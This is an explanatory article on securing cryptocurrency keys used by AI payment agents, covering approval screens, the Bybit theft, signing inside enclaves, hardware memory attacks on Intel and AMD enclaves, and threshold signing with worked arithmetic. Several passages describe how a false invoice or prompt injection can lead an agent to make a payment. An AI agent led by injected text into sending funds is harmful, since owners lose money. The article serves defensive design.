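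For frequent small payments, it is better to use two wallets. Each week the owner uses the hardware wallet to approve one transfer of 20 dollars to a small separate wallet. The agent spends from that wallet without asking, so the owner gives one approval instead of 500.

An approval screen can also mislead the owner if it repeats what the agent wrote. Lightspark, another payments company, warns developers in *Approvals and audit* that its system does not verify the agent's description of a purchase and that the screen should present it as the agent's words. If a false invoice has deceived the agent, its description will probably repeat the false details. The owner should compare the address on the device with one that the supplier gave them earlier, outside the agent's reach.

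### How three Bybit signers approved the wrong transaction

On February 21, 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The account required at least three people to sign, and they used hardware wallets. Bybit did not use an AI agent for these payments, but its signers, like an agent's owner, had to approve transactions that other software prepared.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the theft from the attackers' code and the blockchain record. Bybit managed the targeted account through Safe{Wallet}, a web application for accounts with several owners. The attackers broke into the computer of a Safe{Wallet} developer and added code to the web page. The page worked normally for other customers. When a Bybit signer began a transfer from the targeted account, the code saved a copy of the real transaction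 and replaced its contents. It sent the replacement to the signer's wallet, then put the original details back into the page.

The replacement changed the rules of Bybit's account instead of transferring money. The account was a small program that looked up its rules in a second program, whose address it kept in its first storage slot. The attackers' transaction made the account run a function from a third program, which they had written. The message set a field named "operation" to 1, which means "delegatecall" and lets another program's code run with access to the account's own storage. The function had the same name and inputs as an ordinary token transfer, but it wrote the "recipient" address into the first slot. The account then took its rules from a program that the attackers controlled, and they could withdraw everything without further approvals.

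Rivas and colleagues infer that the signers saw the intended transfer on the web page. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the hardware wallets would have shown different details from the page, but raw transaction data is hard to interpret on such a screen. When Rivas and colleagues tested this with another wallet, a Trezor Model T, it listed the message's fields by name but still showed the most important part as a long string of hexadecimal digits.

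Commentators disagree about how much the signers could have noticed. *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, puts more emphasis on equipment that could not show them what they were signing meant. The second explanation seems more convincing. A specialist could have noticed the 1 in the "operation" field, but Rivas and colleagues found a legitimate Bybit transaction from January with the same value, so even a careful signer might have accepted it.

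Requiring three signatures would have helped if a thief had stolen one device or bribed one employee, but it did not help here because all three people relied on the same web page for a description of the transaction. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* describes an earlier theft from Radiant Capital, a lending project, in which malware on several developers' computers showed them normal transactions while sending malicious ones to their hardware wallets. Neither manual checks of the web page nor simulations (trial runs of a transaction) revealed the problem.

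### Readable displays and what they miss

The usual answer to blind signing is clear signing, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes as a way for users to verify the full transaction details before they approve. Ledger asks application developers to write and submit descriptors for its devices, which are files with instructions for turning a transaction's raw data into readable text. The owner then sees "send 200 USDC" with an address instead of a block of digits. The hardware wallet shows this on its own screen, so the display can still be right when the owner's laptop is compromised.

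The first gap is that the device cannot decode every transaction. Ledger's *Installation*, part of the guide to its program for accounts with several owners, tells users to enable blind signing if they plan to approve data that the device's Ethereum app cannot decode. An owner can instead leave blind signing off and reject such data. That is a sensible default for an agent that only pays invoices, but an agent that uses new trading programs will often need to sign data the device cannot decode.

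Some transactions also contain instructions for another program. EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for signing messages with named fields, lets a wallet label the outer fields, but Rivas and colleagues point out that it does not tell the wallet how to decode the instructions inside. Even a screen that translated the function's name and inputs could have misled Bybit's signers, because the attackers' function imitated a token transfer and would have appeared as a harmless-sounding transfer of zero tokens. To warn the signers, the display would have had to explain that the transaction could replace the account's rules.

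Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler account that can send ether and tokens but cannot run arbitrary outside code, so its wallet screen would have to cover far fewer cases. They also propose an internal service that checks transactions against rules the company sets in advance, because they think it highly likely that people will sometimes sign without reading.

Even when the screen is readable, the owner cannot tell from it whether the payment is justified. If someone has changed the address on the hosting invoice, the device will correctly display 200 USDC and the false address.

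## Signing inside an enclave and checking it

A signer could catch a false payment address by checking it against a list of the company's suppliers before signing. The program that does this must run next to the key, where someone who breaks into the server can neither change the program nor read the key. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor or server that is isolated from the machine's operator and meant to provide this protection.

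### How an enclave differs from an HSM

An HSM runs its manufacturer's software, and most buyers can use only the operations that software offers, such as creating a key or signing a digest. An enclave runs a program its operator chooses. The program can decode a transaction, look up the payee and add up what the agent has spent that day before it signs, and malware on the host can't switch these checks off.

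The drawback is that an enclave needs more new code than an HSM. A laboratory can test an HSM's short list of operations once for all customers, but an enclave program may change with every release, and a mistake in it could approve the wrong payment or reveal the key. Most enclaves also lack the tamper-resistant casing of a good HSM. They keep their data in ordinary memory chips, which allowed researchers to get at it in 2025.

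Intel's SGX isolates part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Nitro Enclaves, which split a second virtual machine off the server that a customer rents. Turnkey, a company that manages keys for other businesses, explains in *Verifiable Foundations* (2025) that this second machine has no disk or network connection and that a restart clears its memory. Its only link to the outside is vsock, a local channel to the rented server. Turnkey and Coinbase, a large US cryptocurrency exchange, both run their signers in Nitro Enclaves.

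### One payment, from measured code to signature

Suppose the company's agent pays the 200 USDC hosting invoice from a wallet in Coinbase's service for developers. An AWS blog post co-written by a Coinbase engineer describes how such a wallet signs transactions.

Before any payment, Coinbase's engineers pack the signing program and a small operating system into one file. When the enclave starts, the Nitro system hashes this file to produce the code's measurement. If someone changes one line of the program, the measurement changes.

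The next step is the attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave is running. According to Turnkey, the enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and uses the private key to sign a document containing the measurement. A chain of certificates connects the public key to an Amazon root certificate, valid until October 2049, much as a browser connects a website's key to an authority it already trusts. Anyone with the document can check that Amazon's system started exactly this file, but not whether the program was written competently and in good faith.

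Because the enclave has no disk, Coinbase stores the wallet's private key elsewhere in encrypted form. Each wallet key has its own encryption key, which is encrypted under a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). To use the wallet, the enclave sends KMS a request to decrypt the encryption key, along with its attestation. KMS decrypts the key only if the measurement matches the one in Coinbase's access rules. Someone who copies the stored keys therefore can't use them, and neither can someone who runs a modified version of the signer. The traffic to KMS passes through the host, but the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, so malware on the host can block the messages but not read them. AWS describes a similar arrangement at Fireblocks, another custody technology company.

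The request must also come from the customer. Coinbase gives each developer an API key for its web servers and a separate credential, the Wallet Secret, for signing requests to the enclave. The program in the enclave verifies that signature itself, so an intruder in Coinbase's web servers cannot forge a customer's request.

The program then checks the payment against the customer's rules, such as limits on the destination address and the amount. If the supplier's address is on the list and 200 USDC is below the limit, the program computes the signature and sends only the signature back to the developer. Signing inside the enclave typically takes less than 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an agent that makes a payment every ten seconds.

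The people who administer this arrangement are its weak point. KMS compares the measurement with a value in its access rules, so an administrator who can edit those rules could enter a different program's measurement, and KMS would release the keys to that program. An attacker could also use the customer's own account. According to Coinbase's *Security*, a developer who loses a Wallet Secret should delete it and generate a new one in Coinbase's web portal. Anyone who takes over the portal login could presumably do the same and then send valid requests. Coinbase recommends protecting the credential with two-factor authentication, preferably a physical security key or a passkey rather than text messages.

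### How Turnkey replaces the key service with people

Turnkey protects its encrypted wallets with a master secret, the Quorum Key, instead of relying on KMS or any other outside key service. Several operators each hold a share of the Quorum Key, and a new enclave can't decrypt any wallet until enough of them have sent it their shares. AWS describes this design in another post, co-written by Turnkey's chief technology officer.

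Before sending a share, each operator builds the software from its source code and compares its measurement with the one in the enclave's attestation. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning the same source code always produces the same file. The operator then encrypts the share with the public key in the attestation. An impostor who presents an old attestation can't decrypt the share, because the matching private key disappeared when the old enclave shut down.

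A group of approvers must also sign the configuration, which names the exact application to run. In Turnkey's example, two of three approvers sign it and three of five operators send shares, so one dishonest engineer can't deploy a tampered signer. Cloud servers can shut down without notice, and repeating these steps by hand would be slow, so Turnkey has designed an alternative called key forwarding. The enclave rebuilds the whole Quorum Key, so Turnkey's design is not threshold signing.

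When a customer's agent requests a signature, several enclaves share the work. A parser extracts details from the unsigned transaction, and a policy engine applies the customer's rules. A signer then decrypts the wallet's seed phrase, derives the account's key from it, signs the transaction, and discards the secrets. The enclaves verify signatures on each other's messages, so the signer rejects a fake approval from another program on the same host. A flaw in the signer could still leak the seed phrase, which would expose every account in that wallet.

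The post claims that even a fully compromised agent cannot move funds outside the limits its operator has set. That is true if the rules cover every kind of transaction, the parser decodes each one correctly, and the agent's credential can't change the rules.

### Keeping the agent outside

Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, a product for AI agents launched on February 11, 2026, also keep only the signer in the enclave. Reppel and Nickerson (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, write that private keys never reach the agent's prompt or its language model. The owner can cap spending per transaction and per session, and the agent can spend within those caps without asking. Their example is an agent that finds a better yield at 3 a.m. and moves the money on its own.

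As with an HSM, the agent has no private key to leak, and the owner can cut off a thief without abandoning the account. Until the owner does so, the thief can spend up to the caps. A false invoice for an amount below the caps can still get through.

The agent's login needs protection too. *Agentic Wallet CLI*, Coinbase's documentation for the command-line version, describes signing in with a one-time code sent by email. The company's agent already reads a mailbox to find invoices. If the wallet's codes go to the same mailbox, anyone who breaks into it may be able to sign in to the wallet. The owner should have the codes sent to a separate email address that the agent can't read.

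Reppel and Nickerson call the wallets non-custodial and promise "true self-custody", which overstates the customer's independence. If the enclave works as described, Coinbase can't read the key, but it runs the enclave, so a customer who has not exported the key can't sign if Coinbase refuses service or shuts down.

### Which Coinbase products ask the owner first

Coinbase offers several products for agents with similar names but different approval rules. The command-line version of Agentic Wallets can trade tokens and send money to other people's addresses, except those that Coinbase's sanctions screening blocks. Another version connects through the tool standard MCP (Model Context Protocol). According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet MCP Tools*, an agent using that version can't send money to arbitrary addresses or change its own limits. It can only pay services that use x402, a protocol that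 lets programs automatically pay a web service's listed price.

Wallet MCP is a separate product that connects an AI assistant to the owner's personal Coinbase Wallet, which may hold far more than an agent's budget. According to Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, the owner must approve every action that sends, swaps or signs. The assistant prepares the action and receives a link, which the owner opens to review and approve it. Even a data purchase of a few cents needs this step, and Coinbase says the x402 feature is currently better suited to larger purchases.

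One approval can cover several blockchain calls, such as one that lets a lending program withdraw tokens and another that makes the deposit. Either all the calls go through or none do, so the owner has to read the whole batch to notice a harmful call among harmless ones.

The approval rule could change. Base's *Approval Mode*, a set of instructions for assistants that use the service, describes manual approval as the only mode today and notes that others may be added. If a future tool skips the approval step, the instructions direct the assistant to follow that tool's description. An owner who relies on the approval screen should therefore check the rules again after updates.

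In November 2026, Coinbase announced spending limits called Agent Controls, but for a different product, Coinbase for Agents, which trades on the owner's behalf. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that the owner can cap the size of each trade and the total traded every 24 hours, and can set a percentage loss at which the agent stops. Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers, according to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*, so the agent can't bypass or change them.

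| Coinbase product | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Agentic Wallets, command line | Send, trade and pay for services, within caps per transaction and per session |
| Agentic Wallets, MCP version | Pay x402 services, within caps per payment and per session |
| Coinbase for Agents | Trade, within any limits the owner has set |
| Wallet MCP | Look up balances and prepare transactions, but not send, swap or sign |

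### Putting the whole agent inside

A developer can also run the whole agent in an enclave and let it use the private key freely. This helps when other people have to trust the developer. Suppose a developer offers an agent that trades customers' deposits. On an ordinary server, the developer could copy the key or change the trading program at any time. If the agent runs in an enclave, the customers can compare its measurement with the published code and check that the code never exports the key or pays the developer. The developer then can't take the deposits, even with full control of the host.

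The attestation's measurement covers the program but not the invoices, web pages and messages the agent reads later, so it reveals little about what the agent will do with the money. Prompt injection works just as well inside an enclave, and there is no separate signer to refuse the payment. If the developer unknowingly includes a malicious package, that package can read the key, and the measurement will still match the published code. If the language model runs on another company's servers, the prompts leave the enclave, and a router can still alter the tool calls.

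An agent also contains far more software than a signer, so customers have more to check. When zkSecurity, which audits security software, reviewed dstack, a system for running applications in isolated virtual machines, it examined whether the builds were reproducible, whether the measurements recorded the necessary events at the right time, and who could reach the virtual machine's interfaces. Few customers could repeat that work after each update. But if the developer gives up the ability to update the agent, there may be no one who can stop it.

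| Threat | Only the signer inside | Whole agent inside, with free use of the key |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on the agent's host | Can request payments within the rules | Can interrupt the agent but not read the key |
| Malicious package in the agent | Can request payments within the rules | Can copy the key |
| False invoice or prompt injection | The rules may stop the payment | Only the agent's own program can stop it |
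| Dishonest developer | Can spend within the rules, and perhaps change them | Can't take the money without changing the code |

A company that runs an agent for its own purposes is better off putting only the signer in the enclave, because it has no depositors to convince and a rule can stop a false payment. A developer who manages other people's money could put the agent in one enclave and a signer that checks rules in another.

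### Three attacks on server memory

Both arrangements depend on the enclave keeping its data secret. In September and October 2025, researchers published three inexpensive attacks that broke this protection on Intel and AMD servers.

The processor in such a server encrypts the enclave's data before writing it to the memory chips. The encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same memory location always produces the same encrypted result. This is fast and needs no extra storage, but the repetition reveals information. If a coded message reads "X7" whenever the answer is yes and "Q2" whenever it is no, an observer can soon work out the answers without breaking the code. Someone who can tamper with the memory can also put an old encrypted value back, and the processor will decrypt it as usual.

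All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the server. WireTap, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the data passing through the interposer and does not change it. According to Intel, the researchers built a dictionary that matches encrypted values with the original data when that data has few possible values. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of an interposer built from second-hand electronics at less than $1,000. The attack recovered the key that an SGX server uses to sign its attestations, in about 45 minutes according to Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

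Battering RAM also changes the data. Its interposer behaves normally at first, then redirects the processor to memory locations that the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). On SGX, this let the researchers read and write protected memory at will. The team came from KU Leuven in Belgium and the universities of Birmingham and Durham in the UK. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than 50 euros.

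WireTap and Battering RAM work on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, works on the newer DDR5. It works against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, even with a recent AMD feature that hides encrypted data from software. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they sometimes obtained attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. They used such keys to bypass Nvidia's protection for AI workloads on graphics processors. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also control the server's operating system kernel, and the attack takes three minutes.

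| Attack | Protection it broke | Cost of equipment | Access it needs | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Physical | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Brief or limited physical | Protected memory; Intel says attestation keys are also at risk |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $1,000 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Signing and attestation keys |

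### Why a forged attestation matters more than one stolen key

A thief who reads a wallet's private key from a server's memory can empty that wallet. A stolen attestation key can expose many wallets, because other systems release secrets to any machine whose attestation they accept.

Suppose a key service gives wallet keys to any genuine Intel server that reports the approved measurement. An attacker buys one of these servers and extracts its attestation key. They can then sign a statement that the approved signer is running in an enclave, when it is running on an ordinary computer whose memory they can read. The key service accepts the statement and sends the wallet keys, even though the attacker has never had physical access to the victim's server.

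The WireTap team demonstrated this kind of damage on Phala and Secret, two networks that run blockchain programs on private data. According to Briefly, the researchers forged attestations and obtained the programs' encryption keys, which let them decrypt the programs' data across the network. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the team said any hacker could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code without the enclave's protection.

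A key service can reduce this risk by also checking which machine signed the attestation and accepting only machines it knows are in a particular data center. A key from the attacker's own server would then be useless. The check also makes it harder for strangers to add servers, which is a serious drawback for projects that want anyone to be able to join.

### The chipmakers' replies and Amazon's enclaves

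In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel stresses that both teams assumed an attacker with direct access to the hardware. SecurityWeek reports that, for the same reason, neither Intel nor AMD appeared concerned about Battering RAM. Both companies published advisories about TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, notes that enclaves have never been meant to resist physical attacks.

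This reply is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and mainly fears hackers and malware, since a physical attacker would have to find the right machine in a guarded building and open it unnoticed. It is much less reassuring when the enclave is supposed to protect customers from the server's owner, who can open the machine at any time. This is often the case for agents that trade with other people's deposits.

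Some attacks need no physical access. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists two from 2023: Downfall, which affected SGX, and CacheWarp, which it calls the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. Intel and AMD have responded to some flaws with updates. Both companies issued fixes after BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the KU Leuven team, but Battering RAM got past them. In May 2026, Graz University of Technology's announcement of a talk there, *Past the Perimeter* (2026), still described memory encryption as reliably bypassable with limited physical access and about $50 of custom hardware.

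None of the three 2025 attacks targeted AWS Nitro Enclaves, which Coinbase and Turnkey use. The researchers broke protections from Intel and AMD, and used the stolen keys against Nvidia's. A stolen Intel or AMD attestation key would not be enough to forge a Nitro attestation, because Nitro's certificate chain leads to Amazon. This does not prove that Nitro would withstand a similar attack. Its customers have to trust Amazon to design the system correctly, guard the root key and control who can touch the servers. Turnkey writes that it trusts the attestations because it trusts Amazon as the infrastructure's operator.

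### What a buyer can check

A provider that advertises an enclave should be able to show what runs in it. The buyer, or an expert they hire, can download the source code, build it and compare the build's measurement with the one in a live attestation. Turnkey publishes the source code of QuorumOS, its enclave operating system, with instructions for reproducing the build. The measurement of that build covers only the operating system, so a buyer who checks nothing else has not checked the program that uses the keys. That program is listed in a separate configuration file, and the attestation contains the file's hash. If the program's source code is not public, a matching hash shows that the provider is running the version it named, but the buyer cannot tell from the hash what that version does.

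The buyer should then pin the measurement, which means saving the approved value and having their own software reject any other, because a check on the day of purchase does not cover later releases. Turnkey offers signed proofs that a particular enclave started with a particular configuration, and others about individual operations, such as whether its policy engine allowed a request. A company can verify these automatically and raise an alarm when the measurement changes. It should have the new code reviewed before accepting the new value, and it needs someone available to do this because a strict check will stop payments after every legitimate update.

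If a key service releases the wallet keys, the buyer should ask who can edit its access rules and whether one person can do so alone. If operators hold shares, as at Turnkey, the buyer should ask how many must agree and whether they all work for the provider. Requiring three approvals from people with the same employer protects against one dishonest employee, but much less against a management decision or a court order.

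The buyer also needs to know where the servers are and who can open them. A service that "runs in a TEE" could be in a guarded Amazon building or on a machine in the developer's office. For Intel and AMD enclaves, the buyer should ask whether the key service accepts attestations from any genuine processor or only from listed machines. If it accepts any genuine processor, securing the provider's building will not stop someone with a forged attestation.

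The buyer should find out whether the private key can leave the enclave and which credential is needed to export it. Coinbase lets developers export keys over an encrypted connection between their own software and the enclave. This is useful if the provider closes or the buyer wants to switch, but the enclave's rules don't restrict what an exported key can sign. The buyer can create an empty test wallet and try to export its key with the agent's credential. If that works, anyone who steals the credential can also take the key.

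## How threshold signing works

An HSM and an enclave each keep a whole private key in one place, where a single flaw or a careless export setting can expose it. Threshold signing divides the key into shares held by several computers, which sign together without rebuilding the key. In a t-of-n arrangement, the holders of any t of the n shares can produce a signature. A thief with fewer than t shares can't sign and learns nothing about the key.

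### Shamir's secret sharing

Threshold signing builds on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A dealer, the person or program that divides the secret, picks a random straight line whose height at zero is the secret. Each holder gets the line's height at a different point. Two holders can draw the line through their points and find the secret, but one holder can't, because lines through a single point can have any height at zero. To require three holders, the dealer uses a parabola, and to require more, a more complicated curve.

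Suppose a company wants any two of three servers to be able to use the key 42. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after division by 97 counts. A dealer picks the slope 7 at random, which gives the line f(x) = 42 + 7x. Server 1 receives f(1) = 49, server 2 receives f(2) = 56 and server 3 receives f(3) = 63.

Server 1 can't work out the key from its share, because every possible key has a slope that fits. The key could be 42 with a slope of 7, or 43 with a slope of 6. Cutting a 12-word seed phrase in half is much weaker, because someone with the first six words has only about 2^62 candidates to try instead of 2^128.

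To recover the key, servers 1 and 3 multiply their shares, 49 and 63, by weights and add the results. In ordinary arithmetic, the weights would be 3/2 and −1/2, giving 73.5 − 31.5 = 42. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only whole numbers, so 1/2 is replaced by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which equals 1 modulo 97. The weights become 50 and 48. The weighted shares are 50 × 49 ≡ 25 and 48 × 63 ≡ 17, and their sum is 42. The weights depend only on which servers take part (servers 1 and 2 would use 2 and −1), so they can be public.

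Shamir's method is good for backups but poor for everyday signing. Each signature requires bringing two shares together on one computer, which then has the whole key. Malware on that computer can copy the key, and the attacker can then sign without the shares. Turnkey's Quorum Key has the same weakness, although it is rebuilt inside an enclave.

### Signing with the shares apart

The Schnorr signature, which some blockchains and many server logins use in one form or another, has a formula that each server can work on separately. An ordinary signer with private key d first picks a secret random number r, called a nonce (unrelated to the transaction counter of the same name), and computes the point R = [r]G. It then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a number c, the challenge. The response is

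z = r + c × d

and the signature consists of R and z. Anyone can verify it by checking that [z]G equals R plus c times the public key.

To sign with the company's key, servers 1 and 3 each pick a nonce, say 10 and 20. They publish only the points [10]G and [20]G, which add up to R = [30]G. If the challenge is 5, each server multiplies its weighted share by 5 and adds its nonce.

| | Server 1 | Server 3 | Sum |
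|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted share | 25 | 17 | 42 |
| Nonce | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Partial response | 10 + 5 × 25 = 38 | 20 + 5 × 17 = 8 | 46 |

A signer with the whole key would have computed the response as 30 + 5 × 42 = 240, which is also 46 modulo 97. The servers send only 38 and 8, so nobody adds up the first two rows. Server 3 can't compute server 1's share from the 38 because it doesn't have the nonce. The network receives one ordinary signature, which doesn't show that two servers made it.

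Anyone could find the key in this example by trying all 97 possibilities, whereas a real key has about 10^77 possible values. The challenge of 5 was chosen by hand, but a real scheme computes it by hashing. The example also doesn't protect the servers against a partner that manipulates the nonces.

### What FROST adds

The last omission is dangerous when many signing sessions run at once. A dishonest server can wait to see the honest servers' nonce points before choosing its own based on them. With enough parallel sessions, it can combine the honest servers' responses into a signature on a message they never approved.

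FROST prevents this by giving each server two nonces per signature. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies two rounds of signing.

1. Each server picks two secret nonces and sends the matching points to a coordinator, a program that passes on messages and needs no secrets.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of points. Each server computes its partial response and deletes its nonces, and the coordinator adds up the responses.

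In the second round, each server multiplies its second nonce by a binding factor and adds the first. The binding factor is a hash of the message, the group's public key, all the published points and the server's number. If server 1's nonces are 4 and 3 and its binding factor is 2, it signs with 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, the nonce in the example. If a dishonest partner changes the message or its own points, the binding factors change and the combination it planned no longer works.

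Using a nonce twice exposes a share. Suppose server 1 in the simplified scheme uses the nonce 10 again when the challenge is 6. Its response is 10 + 6 × 25, which is 63 modulo 97. Subtracting the earlier response of 38 leaves the weighted share, 25, and dividing by the public weight of 50, also modulo 97, gives the share, 49. If server 3 does this calculation, it has two shares and therefore the key. FROST's second nonce adds another unknown, but three responses made with the same pair of nonces are enough to solve for the share.

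Many single-signer programs compute the nonce from the key and the message, so that a faulty random number generator can't cause a repeat. This is unsafe in threshold signing, because a dishonest server could request a signature on the same message twice and change its own point the second time. The honest server would then repeat its nonce while the challenge changed. Connolly and colleagues therefore have each server compute its nonce by hashing fresh random data together with its share. Restoring a server from a backup made between the two rounds could also make it reuse old nonces.

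FROST resists forgery even if the coordinator and up to t − 1 servers are dishonest, but any participating server can block a signature by sending a wrong response or none. The coordinator can check each response against the public point for that server's share ([49]G for server 1) and start again without any server whose response was wrong. The surrounding software has to detect servers that don't respond.

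The servers can also jointly sign the wrong message. Connolly and colleagues recommend that each server validate the message before signing, for example by checking that a cryptocurrency transaction is allowed and intended.

### Creating a key that nobody has seen

The dealer who split 42 into shares also knew the whole key. RFC 9591 leaves key generation to other protocols, but an appendix describes how to use a dealer, who must choose the key randomly, keep it confidential and delete it afterwards. Splitting an existing wallet's key carries the same risk as importing it into an HSM, because an old copy of the whole key may survive.

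Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each server picks its own random line and sends every other server one point on it over an encrypted connection. Each server then adds the points it received to its own point.

| | To server 1 | To server 2 | To server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1's line, 10 + 2x | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Server 2's line, 12 + 4x | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Server 3's line, 20 + x | 21 | 22 | 23 |
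| Share | 49 | 56 | 63 |

The three lines add up to 42 + 7x, so the shares are the same as before. This time no server has the key, because each keeps its own starting number (10, 12 or 20) secret. The servers publish [10]G, [12]G and [20]G instead, which add up to the public key, [42]G.

A dishonest server could hand out points that don't lie on one line, leaving some combinations of servers unable to sign. To prevent this, each server also publishes its slope multiplied by G. Server 3, which received 24 from server 2, can then check that [24]G equals [12]G plus three times [4]G. The servers must all compare the published values they received, since a dishonest server could send different values to each.

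A dishonest party could also wait to see the others' contributions, then choose its own to steer the public key. *Distributed ECDSA Signatures* (Adjedj, Ashur and colleagues, 2026) sets out a sequence of steps to prevent this in the protocol of Fireblocks, a custody company. Each party first commits to its contribution, typically by publishing a hash, and reveals it only after every party has committed. Each must also prove that it knows the secret behind its public point.

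### Why ECDSA is harder to divide

Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts commonly use a different signature, ECDSA. Reis and Santos (2025), in *Improving threshold ECDSA and its applications to AI Agents*, published by the company Nillion, cite a count in which 74 of the top 100 cryptocurrencies use it. They write its main formula as

s = k × (m + r × d)

where d is the private key, m the message's digest and k a secret nonce. The number r is public this time, and comes from the point [1/k]G.

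A Schnorr response multiplies the key by a public challenge, which each server can do with its own share. ECDSA multiplies the key by the nonce, and both must stay secret, because anyone who knows k and the signature can solve the formula for d. If two servers divide both numbers, the product has four parts:

(k₁ + k₂) × (d₁ + d₂) = k₁d₁ + k₁d₂ + k₂d₁ + k₂d₂

With the numbers from the Schnorr example, the nonces are 10 and 20 and the weighted shares are 25 and 17. Server 1 can compute 10 × 25 and server 3 can compute 20 × 17, which add up to 8 modulo 97. The correct product, 30 × 42, is 96. The missing 88 comes from 10 × 17 and 20 × 25, and each server knows only one factor of each product.

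The servers also need [1/k]G without learning k. According to Reis and Santos, the protocols that followed Gennaro and Goldfeder's *Fast Multiparty Threshold ECDSA with Fast Trustless Setup* (2018) use a second divided random number, γ, as a mask. The servers compute k × γ and publish the result, which reveals neither factor. They then divide their parts of γ by this public number to get parts of 1/k. Computing k × γ is another multiplication of divided secrets, so the protocol's security depends on doing such multiplications safely.

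### Multiplying through encryption

Suppose server 1 has the nonce part 10 and server 3 has the key part 17. They must compute two numbers that add up to 10 × 17, which is 73 modulo 97, without revealing their factors to each other.

One solution is homomorphic encryption, which lets someone calculate with an encrypted number without decrypting it. The usual choice is a scheme called Paillier. Server 1 encrypts 10 with its own key and sends the result to Server 3. Server 3 multiplies the encrypted number by 17, adds a random mask, say 85, and sends it back. Server 1 decrypts 255, which is 61 modulo 97. Server 3 keeps −85, which is 12 modulo 97. The two numbers add up to 73, and each looks random on its own. Real masks are much larger, so the full decrypted number also reveals nothing about Server 3's number.

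A dishonest server could encrypt a number outside the allowed range, or use a badly constructed Paillier key, and learn something about its partner's share from what happens next. The servers therefore attach zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a hidden number meets certain conditions without revealing the number. These proofs are slow. Reis and Santos report that, on a laptop, one basic elliptic-curve operation took 0.027 milliseconds and the corresponding Paillier operation took about 500 times as long.

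### Multiplying through oblivious transfer

The other solution is oblivious transfer. A sender offers two messages and the receiver picks one. The sender doesn't find out which, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

Server 1 writes its 10 in binary, as 8 + 2. For each binary digit, server 3 offers two numbers, a random mask and the same mask plus 17 times the digit's place value. Server 1 takes the second number where its digit is 1 and the first where it is 0.

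| Value of the digit | Server 1's digit | Offered for 0 | Offered for 1 | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 78 | 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 40 | 79 | 79 |

The received numbers add up to 158, or 61 modulo 97. The masks add up to 85, so server 3 again keeps −85, or 12. This example uses four binary digits, but a real nonce has about 256. Software produces the many transfers from a few initial ones, mostly with fast operations such as hashing.

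Server 3 could cheat by using a number other than 17 for one digit. If the signature then failed, server 3 would know that server 1 had a 1 there. *Threshold ECDSA in Three Rounds* (Doerner, Kondi and colleagues, 2023) adds a statistical check that catches inconsistent inputs. The protocol, usually called DKLs after its authors' initials, also has a simple key generation step, in which the parties commit, reveal and complain if something doesn't match.

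After the multiplications, both kinds of protocol need only addition. Suppose the servers have split the full product, 96, into 29 and 67, the digest m is 3 and r is 5. Working modulo 97, server 1 computes 10 × 3 + 29 × 5 = 78 and server 3 computes 20 × 3 + 67 × 5 = 7. The sum is 85, the same result as computing with the whole key and nonce.

### Rounds, speed and catching a cheat

The earlier ECDSA protocols stopped when a party misbehaved but did not show which one. In *One Round Threshold ECDSA with Identifiable Abort*, Gennaro and Goldfeder (2020) call this potentially catastrophic because any participant could keep blocking signatures without consequences. Their protocol identifies the culprit, a property known as identifiable abort.

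Their line of work led to CGGMP, the Paillier-based protocol that Fireblocks uses. Reis and Santos compare its versions. The 2021 paper had a four-round version and a seven-round version. The work needed to identify a cheating participant grew with the square of the number of participants in the four-round version, but only in proportion to that number in the seven-round version. A 2024 revision combined the advantages of both in a single four-round protocol. For three participants, Reis and Santos estimate that the revision's most demanding operations take 1.33 seconds and 62 kilobytes of data, compared with 1.66 seconds and 68 kilobytes for the older four-round version.

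The servers can run the first three rounds before the agent has anything to sign, because only the last round needs the transaction. Those three rounds produce a presignature, and an agent that pays every ten seconds could keep a supply of presignatures. Each one contains a nonce, so the servers must never use it twice.

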